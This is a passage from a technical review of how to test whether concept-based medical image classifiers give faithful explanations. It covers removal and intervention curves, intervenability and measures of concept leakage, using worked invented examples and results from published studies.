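A fifth of the scans were held out for testing, so the loss of accuracy is about 22 scans out of 134. The starting values don't match any of the averages in the paper's results tables, so it is unclear which version of the model the researchers tested. They concluded that the classifier "relies strongly on the predicted concepts".

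*CoPA* (2025), which describes another concept-based model, reports a much smaller fall in accuracy but interprets it the same way. In an experiment on Derm7pt, setting the model's confidence in one or two correctly predicted concepts to zero reduced accuracy by 2.4% and 3.2%, respectively. The paper cites this as evidence that the model relies heavily on the concepts and that its explanations are faithful. No study in this group stated in advance how small a fall would count against its model.

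### Where the curve has to end

In a strict bottleneck, the design determines where the curve ends. Once every score is zero, the head receives the same input for every patient, so it returns the same output, $f(0, \dots, 0)$. Every melanoma then gets the same output as every harmless mole, and the AUC is exactly 0.5. The model also gives every patient the same diagnosis, so its accuracy equals the share of patients who have that diagnosis.

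The example head has a constant of −2, so without any scores it assigns every lesion a melanoma probability of 0.119 and classifies it as harmless. Suppose 30% of the test lesions are melanomas and the model starts with an accuracy of 82%. Removing all the scores lowers accuracy to 70%, a loss of 12 points. With a constant of 1, the head would instead classify every lesion as a melanoma, and accuracy would fall to 30%, a loss of 52 points. The second curve falls much further because of the head's default diagnosis.

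The curve of any strict bottleneck that starts above its floor must therefore fall if the thresholds go low enough. A fall in MICA's accuracy does not separate a faithful version of MICA from an unfaithful one, because both would lose accuracy. The AUC of 50% that Wang and colleagues reported does not separate them either, because every strict bottleneck reaches that value.

However, the head of their full model also receives the unnamed scores, so the named findings are not a strict bottleneck. If the researchers had zeroed only the named scores, the unnamed ones could still have separated benign from malignant cases, and the AUC would probably have stayed above 50%. They may have zeroed the unnamed scores too, or tested a version without them, or the unnamed scores may have contributed little. It is unclear from their account which explanation is right. If they did zero both kinds, part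 of the fall in AUC came from removing concepts that no doctor could read.

The hypergraph model is a concept embedding model, so it also gives the head a vector computed from the image, even when a concept's score is zero. This could explain why the AUC was still 70.21% at the lowest threshold, although scores below 0.1 also remained in place and could have contributed. The model kept 55% of its original margin over the chance level of 50%. Setting all 45 scores to zero would show how much of that margin came from the vectors, because the scores could no longer contribute to it.

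### What else shapes the curve

The slope depends on the encoder as well as the head. If an encoder outputs only 0.02 or 0.98, every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 removes the same concepts, so the curve is flat over that range. A less confident encoder, whose scores are more spread out, produces a gradual decline with the same head. A steady slope is therefore not evidence that a model uses its concepts more faithfully than one whose curve has a single step.

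Removing a concept can also correct a wrong diagnosis. If the example lesion is harmless, the original probability of 0.574 is a false alarm, and removing the veil corrects it. All the weights in this head are positive, so zeroing scores can only change diagnoses from melanoma to harmless. Accuracy falls on melanomas and rises on harmless moles, and the two effects can cancel out, so even a head that relies on every score could have a nearly flat accuracy curve. Counting how many diagnoses change, right or wrong, avoids this problem and fits Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that a test of faithfulness should not depend on correct answers.

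These effects could also explain the irregular curves in Wang and colleagues' study. The 254 breast images are split into five test folds of about 51 each, so one changed diagnosis moves a fold's accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In the lung dataset, radiologists graded properties such as how round a nodule is, and the researchers rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1. A zero for roundness therefore means to the head that the nodule is far from round, which is itself a finding. Their equations also suggest that the head takes logits on the other three datasets, where a zero means the encoder gives the finding a 50% probability, not that the finding is absent.

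### Renaming the concepts

For $n$ test images, and with $f$ standing for the diagnosis that the head selects, accuracy at threshold $\tau$ is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde{c}^{(m)}(\tau)) = y^{(m)}\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The formula contains the encoder's scores, the head and the diagnosis labels $y$, but not the expert's concept labels $c$ or the names of the concepts.

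The removal curve therefore stays the same however the concepts are renamed. Suppose a programmer swaps the names of the veil and the streaks in the finished model. The report for the example lesion would now show strong evidence of irregular streaks and little evidence of a veil, although the encoder had computed the opposite. A dermatologist would receive false explanations for many patients, but the curve would not change.

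Comparing concept scores with expert labels is the usual way to test whether each score measures the concept it is named after, which a removal curve can't show. Bie and colleagues made this comparison separately on Derm7pt, where MICA detected the blue-whitish veil with 84.4% accuracy and streaks with 71.3%. But these figures don't show what in the image produced each score.

Sarkar and colleagues' model learned ten concepts from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, without any concept labels. Removing concept evidence cut the accuracy of its concept-based predictions from 90.86% to 43.19%. By the logic of the test, the ten concepts explained the predictions faithfully, although nobody had said what any of them meant.

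A concept model can be accurate even when its concepts are random. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept layer of post-hoc concept models with random projections, so that each "concept" was a randomly weighted sum of the trained network's internal activations. These models reached competitive accuracy on standard benchmarks. To explain this, they considered activations that vary along only $m$ independent directions. With at least $m$ random concepts, a classification head can recover the original activations from the concept values and reproduce the original classifier's output exactly. Because that output would depend entirely on the random concepts, setting them all to zero would reduce performance to the floor, just as it would with real clinical findings.

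An intervention that uses concept labels can detect scrambled concept names. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model for everyday images and birds whose developers raised the scores of concepts labeled as present. On the birds, this raised accuracy from 76.46% to 83.16%. When they shuffled which label went with which score, the same edit lowered accuracy to 53.54%. An object detector produced the labels, so the reliability of this comparison depends on the detector's accuracy.

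### Controls that would strengthen the test

A falling curve shows that the head relies on the units it receives. This is expected in a strict bottleneck, but more informative for a model with other routes from image to diagnosis, since a network that predicted concepts and diagnosis side by side would produce a flat line. The hypergraph result rules out that possibility for the placenta model. Showing that the head relies on the particular concepts an explanation cites requires comparing their removal with other removals.

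Removing random units supplies a baseline. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports this control for the concepts with the largest contributions to each prediction, alongside the same number of concepts drawn at random from those that had contributed positively. ImageNet is a large collection of everyday photographs, and the table shows accuracy in percent:

| Concepts removed | ImageNet, largest | ImageNet, random | Birds, largest | Birds, random |
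|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.74 | 81.74 | 76.46 | 76.46 |
| 1 | 59.91 | 74.51 | 43.16 | 58.79 |
| 3 | 12.87 | 47.80 | 7.58 | 27.24 |
| 5 | 3.86 | 22.08 | 2.02 | 8.51 |

Removing three random concepts lowered the ImageNet model's score by 34 points, twice the largest drop in the placenta study. Without the random baseline, someone could have presented that drop as proof that the three were the right concepts to cite. The evidence for the ranking is that removing the largest contributors lowered the score by 35 points more than removing random concepts did. This is a demanding comparison because each prediction used only about ten concepts, so the random draws often included some of the important ones.

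Removing the concepts ranked least important also tests the ranking, because the diagnosis should hardly change. On ImageNet, keeping only the three largest contributors left accuracy at 79.16%, compared with 54.91% for three random ones. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead compares predictions with those from the full set of concepts, so its test doesn't depend on correct answers. Keeping only ten selected concepts gave the same prediction in 62% to 88% of cases, and agreement fell to between 26% and 48% when those ten were removed.

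For a linear head, "matters least" should refer to weight times score, because the streaks in the melanoma example have the largest weight but the smallest effect when removed. Selecting concepts by score alone, as the threshold test does, is also wrong, because it would remove a veil with a score of 0.9 first even if the head gave the veil no weight.

Replacing a score with its average over many patients, instead of zero, would make the edit less extreme. Setting the veil and network scores to invented averages of 0.3 and 0.4 lowers the example's melanoma probability to 0.321, compared with 0.168 when both are zero. The drop is smaller because an average score represents a typical patient, while zero represents a patient without the finding. Averages also allow the test to include low scores. A diagnosis of "harmless" may depend on the absence of a veil, but the threshold test never changes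 a veil score of 0.05. Raising that score to 0.3 would show how much its low value contributed to the diagnosis.

Setting many concepts to zero may also give the head inputs unlike those in its training data. In the multimodal model, setting every concept without a positive label to zero reduced ImageNet accuracy from 81.74% to 50.73%, although this should mostly have removed false evidence. Replacing all scores with yes-or-no labels caused a similar loss, which the developers attributed partly to unfamiliar inputs and partly to findings that the detector had missed. Using average scores instead of zeros doesn't fully solve the problem, because a value such as 0.3 is also unfamiliar to a head trained on zeros and ones. If every score is set to its average, the output is again the same for all patients and the AUC is still 0.5.

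The most direct control compares each observed change with the contribution stated in the explanation. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) does this for language models. A concept counts as hidden if its measured effect exceeds its stated effect by more than 1 on the paper's scale, and as unsound if the stated effect exceeds the measured effect by more than 1. One model had 12 hidden and 25 unsound concepts. A medical version would list, for each finding, the contribution the doctor saw and the change after the finding was removed.

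This control only works if the two numbers can differ. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) subtracts the stated contributions of the top concepts from a class score that is the sum of all the contributions, and reports the drop as faithfulness. The drop equals the subtracted contributions by definition, so a large drop shows only that those contributions were large. The same is true of a linear head such as MICA's if the explanation reports weight times score.

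MICA instead reports percentages, which it obtains by applying a softmax to the products of weights and concept logits. A softmax raises $e$ to the power of each product and divides by the total, so every concept gets a positive share. In the melanoma example, the products are 1.2 for the veil, 0.4 for the streaks and 0.7 for the network, so their shares would be 48.6%, 21.9% and 29.5%. If irregular dots and globules were added as a fourth concept with a weight of zero, their product would be 0. Because $e^0$ is 1, they would still get a 12.8% share of the diagnosis, even though removing them would leave the melanoma probability at exactly 0.574.

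## Correcting concepts to the expert's labels

An intervention curve tracks a model's performance as researchers correct more of its concept scores to the expert's labels. Because it uses these labels, the curve can reveal a score whose name doesn't match what it measures, which a removal curve cannot. The standard form of the test comes from a 2020 experiment on knee X-rays.

### The knee X-ray experiment

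Koh and colleagues used X-rays of 4,172 people with knee arthritis or a high risk of it, and counted each knee at each visit as one data point. They trained their models on 21,340 data points from 2,456 people and tested them on 11,320 from 1,295 others. The models predicted radiologists' grades of the arthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which ran from 0 to 3 after the researchers merged the two lowest grades. The ten concepts were bone spurs and hardened bone, each at four places in the joint, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides.

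To choose an order, they corrected one concept at a time on a separate validation set and ranked the concepts by how much each correction improved the predicted grade. On the test set they corrected the top concept for every X-ray, then the top two, and so on up to all ten. Correcting two concepts reduced the root mean square error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

The independently trained model was slightly worse than the models trained under the other schemes before any correction, but better once all ten concepts had their true values. Only its head had been trained on true values, so the corrected inputs were more like its training data.

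The knee data favor corrections in two ways. Radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so the true concepts are very informative about it. The concept labels also depend partly on the grade. Radiologists had assessed the findings other than joint space narrowing only in people with a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed an earlier study and set these findings to zero. Correcting a bone spur score to zero in such a person gives the head information that came from the arthritis grade, since nobody had looked for the spur. Some of the fall in error may therefore come from this rule.

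A single radiologist supplied most of the concept labels. Koh and colleagues took the result as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but noted that showing this would require studies with people.

### What the expert's labels add

In an example with invented figures, a melanoma has irregular streaks but no blue-whitish veil, and the encoder gives the veil, the streaks and the pigment network 0.4 each. The head from the earlier example, with weights of 1.5, 2 and 1 and a constant of −2, gives a melanoma probability of 0.450, so it misses the melanoma at a cutoff of 0.5. When an expert corrects the veil to 0 and the streaks to 1, the probability rises to 0.599 and the diagnosis becomes correct.

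If we swap the names of the veil and streak scores in the finished model, the expert's 0 for the veil overwrites the score that measures streaks, and the 1 for streaks overwrites the score that measures the veil. The probability is then 0.475, and the model still misses the melanoma. Over many images, swaps like this flatten the intervention curve or make it fall.

The swap can change the result only on images where the expert's labels for the two findings differ. The lesion in the earlier worked example had both a veil and streaks, so correcting both would give the same result under either set of names. Swapping the names of two findings would also have little effect on the curve if they nearly always occur together or have similar weights.

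Correcting a concept score, like any other edit to the scores, can't show that the encoder detected the veil in the photograph. Once every concept in a strict bottleneck has been set to its true value, the last point on the curve depends only on the head and the labels.

### Four ways to summarize a curve

Let $A_j$ be the accuracy after $j$ corrections in a model with $k$ concepts. Three common summaries are

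$$\text{gain per correction} = \frac{A_j - A_0}{j}, \qquad \text{area} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{A_{j-1}+A_j}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy with all concepts corrected} = A_k$$

A fourth is the intervention score of Parisini and colleagues. They train a new head of the same kind on the expert's concept labels and subtract the tested head's accuracy from the new head's, using the true concepts for both:

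$$S_{\text{int}} = A_{\text{ref}} - A_k$$

The new head's accuracy, $A_{\text{ref}}$, is the best that this kind of head can achieve with these concepts. If the true concepts allow only 88% accuracy, the remaining 12% should not count against the tested head.

The following table shows the results of all four for three invented models with three concepts each. A newly trained head reaches 88% for these models. The first two models share a head and differ only in their encoders.

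| Invented model | Accuracy after 0, 1, 2 and 3 corrections | Gain per correction | Area | $S_{\text{int}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate encoder | 86%, 87%, 88%, 88% | 0.7 points | 0.873 | 0 |
| Weak encoder | 70%, 80%, 86%, 88% | 6.0 points | 0.817 | 0 |
| Unresponsive model | 84%, 84%, 84%, 84% | 0 points | 0.840 | 0.88 − 0.84 = 0.04 |

Gain per correction favors the weak encoder because it leaves the most mistakes to correct. The area includes the starting accuracy, so the unresponsive model gets a larger area than the weak encoder even though corrections never improve its accuracy. Accuracy with all concepts corrected and $S_{\text{int}}$ are better for comparing heads because neither depends on the encoder or the order of corrections. Gain per correction and area are more relevant to a clinic, since a doctor will rarely correct every finding.

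$S_{\text{int}}$ can differ between models with nearly identical accuracy. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic images of simple shapes, giving concept accuracy ten times as much weight in one as in the other. Both predicted the concepts and classes without error, to three decimal places. $S_{\text{int}}$ was 0.000 for the model with the larger weight and 0.674 for the other, a difference they attribute to leakage. In another pair, trained on synthetic tabular data, a model using probabilities scored 0.000 and one using logits scored 0.301, although both predicted more than 99% of the concepts correctly.

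A score of zero is weaker evidence. In an independently trained model with binary scores, the tested head was already trained on the true labels, so $S_{\text{int}}$ is zero by construction, even if the encoder produces random noise. For models with logits, the score also depends on the finite value chosen to represent certainty. Koh and colleagues suspected that such values weakened corrections on bird photographs. Before any correction, a joint model whose head received probabilities misclassified 22.4% of birds, compared with 19.9% for one whose head received logits, but it responded better to corrections.

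### Intervenability

Accuracy changes only when a diagnosis crosses a cutoff. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) define a measure that also registers smaller changes. Intervenability is the average fall in the diagnostic loss $L_Y$ after someone edits the concepts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c'\sim\pi}\Big[L_Y\big(f(\hat{c}),y\big) - L_Y\big(f(c'),y\big)\Big]$$

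Here $c'$ is the edited set of concept values, and $\pi$ is the rule for choosing which concepts to edit and what values to give them. Correcting a random subset to the expert's labels is one such rule. A positive result means the edits improved the predictions on average.

In the earlier worked example, suppose the lesion is a melanoma and the loss is the negative logarithm of the melanoma probability. Correcting the veil lowers the loss by 0.118 and correcting the streaks lowers it by 0.416, but correcting the pigment network raises it by 0.359. Choosing one of the three corrections at random gives an intervenability of 0.058 for this lesion. This average is small even though two of the three corrections change the loss substantially.

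The researchers extended the measure to ordinary networks, which have no concept scores to overwrite. They divide the network at an intermediate layer, so that the first part turns the image into activations $z$ and the remaining layers $t$ turn $z$ into a diagnosis. The intervention then has three steps:

1. Train a probe $q$, a small model that predicts the concepts from the activations, on a set of images with concept labels.
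2. Look for new activations $z'$ that stay close to the originals but from which the probe reads the desired concept values:

$$z' \in \arg\min_{\tilde{z}}\; \lambda\,L_C\big(q(\tilde{z}),c'\big) + d(z,\tilde{z})$$

3. Pass $z'$ through the remaining layers to get a new diagnosis.

In the second step, $L_C$ penalizes mismatch between the probe's output and the requested concepts, $\lambda$ sets how strictly the output must match them, and $d$ is the distance between the old and new activations. Intervenability is the average of $L_Y(t(z),y) - L_Y(t(z'),y)$.

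A probe can read a concept from a network's activations even when the network doesn't use that concept. Suppose a layer has two activations, the probe reads the veil from the first, and the remaining layers use only the second. Editing the veil changes the first activation, so the diagnosis stays the same. Probe accuracy alone can't show whether the diagnosis depends on the veil.

#### Results on chest X-rays

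Laguna and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, and on CheXpert, a similar one from Stanford. Both have 14 yes-or-no labels extracted from radiologists' reports. The diagnosis was whether the X-ray showed any finding, which ties it closely to the other 13 labels, and those served as the concepts. The researchers kept one X-ray per patient, left out uncertain labels and trained each model from ten random starts. The table gives average AUCs before any intervention on MIMIC-CXR and describes what corrections did:

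| Model | Concept AUC | Diagnosis AUC | Effect of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.743 | 0.789 | No useful effect |
| Joint concept bottleneck | 0.744 | 0.765 | Less effective than in the fine-tuned network |
| Post-hoc concept model | 0.707 | 0.801 | Slight gain, no gain or a loss |
| Network fine-tuned for intervenability | 0.744 | 0.808 | More effective than in the bottleneck |

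The results on CheXpert were similar. By AUC, the probe predicted the findings from the ordinary network about as well as the bottleneck did, yet editing them in the ordinary network did not improve the diagnosis. The researchers suggest that the network may not rely strongly on these findings. The probe may also be partly responsible. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to performance on rare findings, was only 0.170, against 0.224 for the bottleneck. On animal photographs, a nonlinear probe and a larger $\lambda$ both made corrections more effective. A negative result therefore applies to a network with a particular probe and value of $\lambda$.

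Ordinary networks did respond to corrections on the animal photographs and synthetic data. When the synthetic concepts contained all the information needed for the prediction, a concept bottleneck benefited much more from corrections than an ordinary network. With an incomplete concept set, ordinary networks predicted better than the bottleneck, and corrections made the post-hoc concept model worse. The method also worked on small everyday photographs whose concept labels came from a vision-language model.

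Fine-tuning for intervenability trains the layers after the edited activations to reduce the diagnostic loss once the edits are made, and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. On synthetic data, it still worked when the labeled examples were cut to 0.5% of the original validation set. Two other ways of fine-tuning with concept labels were either harmful or less effective on the same data.

The fine-tuned network scores well on a quantity its developers trained it to maximize. They measured the improvement on separate test images, so it is a real benefit for someone who wants to correct the model. But fine-tuning changed the remaining layers, so their response to an edited finding is not evidence about how the original network reached its diagnoses. A hospital that wanted to explain the network it already used would still have only the result from before fine-tuning.

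### Editing in both directions

*CoPA*, the dermoscopy model whose corruption results appeared in the previous section, also went through the opposite test. Each concept in this model has several possible values, such as "typical" and "atypical" for the pigment network, with confidences that add up to 1. For a correction, the researchers took one or two concepts that the model had got wrong and set the confidence in the true value to 1. A corruption set it to 0 for concepts that the model had got right. Accuracy on Derm7pt started at 86.0%:

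| Edit | One concept | Two concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 86.5% (+0.5) | 87.1% (+1.1) |
| Corruption | 83.6% (−2.4) | 82.8% (−3.2) |

Testing both corrections and corruptions is more informative than testing either alone. If the concept names were scrambled, supposed corrections would usually reduce accuracy, as corruptions do. If the head uses the findings roughly as dermatologists do, we would expect accuracy to rise after corrections and fall after corruptions.

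This evidence is weak, though, because the test set was small. It held 15% of 827 cases, or about 124 images, so one image equals 0.8 percentage points. Averaged over three runs, the gains correspond to about 0.6 and 1.4 images per run, and the losses to about three and four. These are net figures, so newly correct and newly wrong diagnoses may partly cancel out.

The model started at 86% accuracy, so corruption could make far more diagnoses wrong than correction could make right. Correction was also possible only where the model had made a concept error, whereas nearly every image had a correct concept that could be corrupted. The larger effect of corruption therefore does not mean that the model responds more strongly to bad information than to good.

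The gain is small given how many concept errors the model made. Its concept accuracy was 77.1%, or about 1.6 wrong concepts out of seven per image. About 17 of the 124 diagnoses were wrong at the start, and correcting up to two concepts per image reduced that number by only one or two. The remaining mistakes may depend on information outside the seven concepts, on uncorrected concept errors, or on how the head combines the findings. Accuracy changes of this size are as compatible with moderate reliance on the concepts as with the heavy reliance the paper infers.

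### A lung model that did not need its concepts

Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*, ran a broader set of edits under a protocol that they describe as prespecified. Their model classifies lung nodules on CT scans as benign or malignant. It predicts eight properties that radiologists rate, including calcification and spiculation (spikes extending from the nodule's edge). It also has a residual pathway, and the malignancy logit is the sum of two parts:

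$$\ell = \ell_{\text{latent}} + \gamma\,\ell_{\text{concept}}$$

The first part comes from unnamed image features and the second from the concepts. The weight $\gamma$ starts at about 0.35 and changes during training, so a reader looking at a diagram of the model would expect the concepts to contribute to the diagnosis.

The researchers fixed the trained model and its cutoff, a malignancy probability of 0.23, before the test. They then replaced all the concept values at once for each of 158 test nodules and left the image features unchanged:

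| Concept values used | AUC | Average absolute change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 94.35% | 0 |
| Zeros | 94.36% | 0.0025 |
| Averages over the nodules | 94.36% | 0.0002 |
| Values from other nodules | 94.34% | 0.0003 |
| Values from radiologists' ratings | 94.36% | 0.0003 |

None of these edits changed a diagnosis. The last column averages absolute changes, so increases in some patients could not have canceled out decreases in others. The model also made many concept predictions that could be corrected. For the six properties rated from 1 to 5, its predictions matched the radiologists' category exactly in only 46% to 65% of cases, depending on the property.

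The average concept error was 0.182 for nodules that the model misclassified and 0.130 for those it classified correctly, a statistically significant difference. Replacing the predicted concepts with radiologists' ratings fixed none of the wrong diagnoses, so a more likely explanation than concept errors causing them is that difficult nodules make both concept prediction and diagnosis harder. Without the interventions, the difference in error would have made the concepts look important to the model's diagnoses.

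The concepts also contained enough information for diagnosis. In a separate comparison on validation data, a version that used only the concepts reached an AUC of 94.37%, against 95.21% for the full model. The full model could get the same kind of information from its image features and relied on those instead. Training without the concept labels lowered the AUC to 90.63%, which suggests that the labels helped the network learn better features, although each version was trained only once. Ali and colleagues therefore describe the concepts mainly as an aid to training and do not treat them as a causal explanation of the diagnoses. Listing spiculation as the reason for one of this model's diagnoses would be misleading, even if the spiculation score were correct.

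### Usefulness and faithfulness

An intervention curve mainly measures whether doctors get a better diagnosis when they correct the model's concepts. Someone checking the model's explanations wants to know whether they describe how it reached its original diagnosis, and the answer to that can be different.

A model with few concept errors gains little from correction. If an encoder with binary scores makes no mistakes, corrections change no scores and the curve is flat, whether the head uses every finding or only one. Corruption is more informative here because it does not depend on the encoder's mistakes.

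A large gain can also accompany a false explanation. Suppose another head has weights of 0 for the veil, 3 for the streaks and 1 for the pigment network, with a constant of −2 (again invented). For the lesion from the worked example, with scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, it gives a melanoma probability of 0.332. Correcting all three concepts raises the probability to 0.731, so the model now correctly diagnoses a melanoma it had missed. An explanation that cited the veil as a reason would still be false, because the whole improvement came from the streaks.

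The knee X-ray experiment shows a similar tension in real data. Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer head with a linear one, whose weights are easier to interpret. The linear head did worse on the usual test because corrections were less effective, although concept accuracy and accuracy before correction were similar. They could not explain the difference.

### Measuring the signed change in each case

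A closer measure of faithfulness compares the change in each patient's output with the change that the explanation implies. Let $\ell$ be the melanoma logit and $\tilde{c}$ the scores after correcting concept $i$ alone. The signed change is

$$\Delta_i = \ell(\tilde{c}) - \ell(\hat{c})$$

Suppose the report for the lesion in the worked example says that all three findings raise the probability of melanoma. If the lesion is a melanoma and the cutoff is 0.5, the corrections have these effects:

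| Correction | Change in logit | Change in probability | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-whitish veil, 0.8 to 1 | +0.3 | +0.072 | Stays right |
| Irregular streaks, 0.2 to 1 | +1.6 | +0.296 | Stays right |
| Atypical network, 0.7 to 0 | −0.7 | −0.173 | Becomes wrong |

By accuracy, the first two corrections have no effect and the third does damage. Yet the head responds as the report implies in all three cases: the probability rises when a score goes up and falls when a score goes down. To count such agreement over many patients, let $s_i$ be +1 if the explanation says that the finding raises the probability and −1 if it says that the finding lowers it. The response agrees with the explanation when

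$$s_i\,(c_i - \hat{c}_i)\,\Delta_i > 0$$

This count follows Jacovi and Goldberg's rule because it can be computed without the true diagnosis. It would also credit an explanation that correctly reported a negative weight for the veil.

The size of the change matters as well as its sign. In the lung model, a change of 0.0003 in the right direction would count as agreement, even though the concepts hardly affected the diagnosis. Researchers should therefore report the signed changes next to the contributions stated in the explanation. Logits are better than probabilities here, because the same change in a logit produces a much smaller change in probability near 0 or 1 than near 0.5.

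Correcting a concept still changes the output only slightly when the encoder is nearly right. Setting each concept to present and then to absent avoids this problem. For the example lesion, the melanoma probability differs between the two settings by 0.357 for the veil, 0.395 for the streaks and 0.245 for the network. Correcting the veil moved the probability by only 0.072, which understates how strongly the head responds to the veil.

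Signed changes are a poor way to detect misnamed concepts. If the veil and streak scores swapped names, increasing either score would still raise the melanoma probability, so every sign would agree with the report. Detecting the swap requires both the expert's concept labels and the true diagnoses, as in an intervention curve.

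## When concept scores carry hidden information about the diagnosis

A concept score can match the expert's label and still carry more information about the diagnosis than the label does, a problem called leakage. Suppose a model scores only one concept, irregular streaks. When streaks are present, its encoder outputs 0.93 for melanomas and 0.88 for harmless moles. Both scores mean "present", but the head can learn to diagnose melanoma above 0.905 and a harmless mole below it.

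The encoder can produce such a difference because it receives the whole image. It might respond to a blue-whitish veil, which this model does not score, by adding 0.05 to the streak score. The following table shows 200 invented lesions and a head whose melanoma logit is $50(\hat{c} - 0.905)$, where $\hat{c}$ is the streak score:

| Lesions | Number | Streak score | Melanoma probability | After correction |
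|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas with streaks | 60 | 0.93 | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Harmless moles with streaks | 40 | 0.88 | 0.223 | 0.991 |
| Melanomas without streaks | 20 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Harmless moles without streaks | 80 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the model detects streaks perfectly and diagnoses 180 of the 200 lesions (90%) correctly. When an expert confirms the streaks, scores of 0.93 and 0.88 both become 1, which erases the difference between them. The model therefore diagnoses every lesion with streaks as a melanoma, and its accuracy falls to 70%.

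The explanations were misleading before anyone corrected a score. Two patients could both receive the report "irregular streaks present", one diagnosed with melanoma and the other with a harmless mole, and nothing in the reports would explain the difference. A removal test would not reveal the problem, because setting the streak score to zero changes every melanoma diagnosis to "harmless". Checking the direction of the changes would not reveal it either, because a higher streak score always raises the melanoma probability.

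### Why training allows leakage

Research on leakage goes back to 2021. Espinosa Zarlenga cites the saliency-map work by Margeloiu and colleagues and a paper by Mahinpei and colleagues. The second paper, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that when concept scores are probabilities or logits, the head can use information in them about other concepts or the diagnosis. Unlike a yes-or-no score, a number such as 0.93 can carry this extra information in its decimal places.

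Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training objective penalizes a score for failing to predict its concept, but not for encoding other information. They point out that, in the worst case, a single score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. The bottleneck limits how many scores reach the head, but not how much information they carry.

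Parisini and colleagues show this in a synthetic example with two yes-or-no concepts, where the correct answer is "yes" if either concept is present. They trained three models and plotted the distribution of scores for one concept. In an independently trained model with binary scores, the distribution was close to that of the true concept. In a jointly trained model that gave the concepts as much weight as the answer, the scores also varied with the answer and with the other concept. In a third model, with the weight on concepts cut to 0.01, the distribution looked more like that of the answer than that of the concept. The first two models had essentially the same concept accuracy, so the difference between them could not be detected from accuracy alone.

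### Measuring leakage with mutual information

Parisini and colleagues compare how much a learned score reveals about the diagnosis with how much the true concept reveals. They use two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(y)$ measures how uncertain the diagnosis $y$ is before anyone sees a concept. The mutual information $I(c_i, y)$ is the amount by which knowing concept $c_i$ reduces that uncertainty. Dividing the second by the first gives $R(z) = I(z, y)/H(y)$, the share of the uncertainty about the diagnosis that a quantity $z$ removes. The concepts-task leakage score for concept $i$ compares the learned score with the true concept:

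$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\big(0,\; R(\hat{c}_i) - R(c_i)\big)$$

In the example, 40% of the lesions are melanomas, so the diagnosis has an entropy of 0.971 bits. Knowing the true streak label lowers this entropy by 0.125 bits, and knowing the learned score lowers it by 0.610 bits. Dividing the difference by 0.971 gives a leakage score of 0.50. If the encoder had given 0.93 to every lesion with streaks, the leakage score would have been zero. A model's overall CTL is the average of its concepts' leakage scores.

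Interconcept leakage is extra information about other concepts. Let $Q(a, b) = I(a, b)/\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$ be the information that two quantities share, scaled by their entropies. For concepts $i$ and $j$, the score is

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; Q(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - Q(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

Suppose that streaks and veils each occur in half of all lesions, independently of each other, so their true labels share no information. Suppose also that the veil score takes only two values, and that the encoder gives streaks a score of 0.93 when they occur with a veil, 0.88 when they occur without one, and 0.05 when they are absent. The two scores then share 0.5 bits of information. The entropy is 1.5 bits for the streak score and 1 bit for the veil score, so the interconcept leakage is $0.5/\sqrt{1.5}$, or 0.41. A doctor who corrected the streak score would also remove some of the model's information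 about the veil.

Real concept scores take many values, so Parisini and colleagues estimate these quantities from the distances between neighboring data points. They treat model A as leakier than model B only if both leakage scores are clearly higher in A, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same.

The concepts-task score can overstate leakage or miss it because of how it is calculated. Expert labels are often yes or no even when a finding varies in severity. If thick, widespread streaks suggest melanoma more strongly than faint ones, an encoder that gives them a higher score is measuring streaks in more detail than the label does, but the formula would count the extra information as leakage. The formula can also miss real leakage, because a concept score that detects streaks poorly loses information about the diagnosis, and this loss can offset what leaks in. And because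 the formula is applied to one concept at a time, it can't detect information that appears only when the head combines several concept scores.

### The older oracle impurity score

Espinosa Zarlenga and other co-authors had proposed a different measure in 2023, the oracle impurity score. For each pair of concepts, the evaluator trains a small neural network to predict the true label of concept $j$ from the learned score of concept $i$, and records its AUC as $\pi_{ij}(\hat{c}, c)$. The same procedure with the true label of concept $i$ as the input gives $\pi_{ij}(c, c)$. For $k$ concepts, the score is

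$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(\pi_{ij}(\hat{c}, c) - \pi_{ij}(c, c)\big)^2}$$

It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values mean more leakage. Because it considers only information about other concepts, it would not detect leakage in the one-concept model above.

Parisini and colleagues found two further problems with the oracle impurity score. Independently trained models with binary concept scores have no leakage by their definition, yet the score was well above zero for these models, often about as high as for models that leaked heavily. It also changed a great deal when they repeated the measurement on the same model, because each repetition trains new networks. The niche impurity score, a related measure of information spread over groups of concepts, was also high for the binary models, while the two scores proposed by Parisini and colleagues stayed close to zero.

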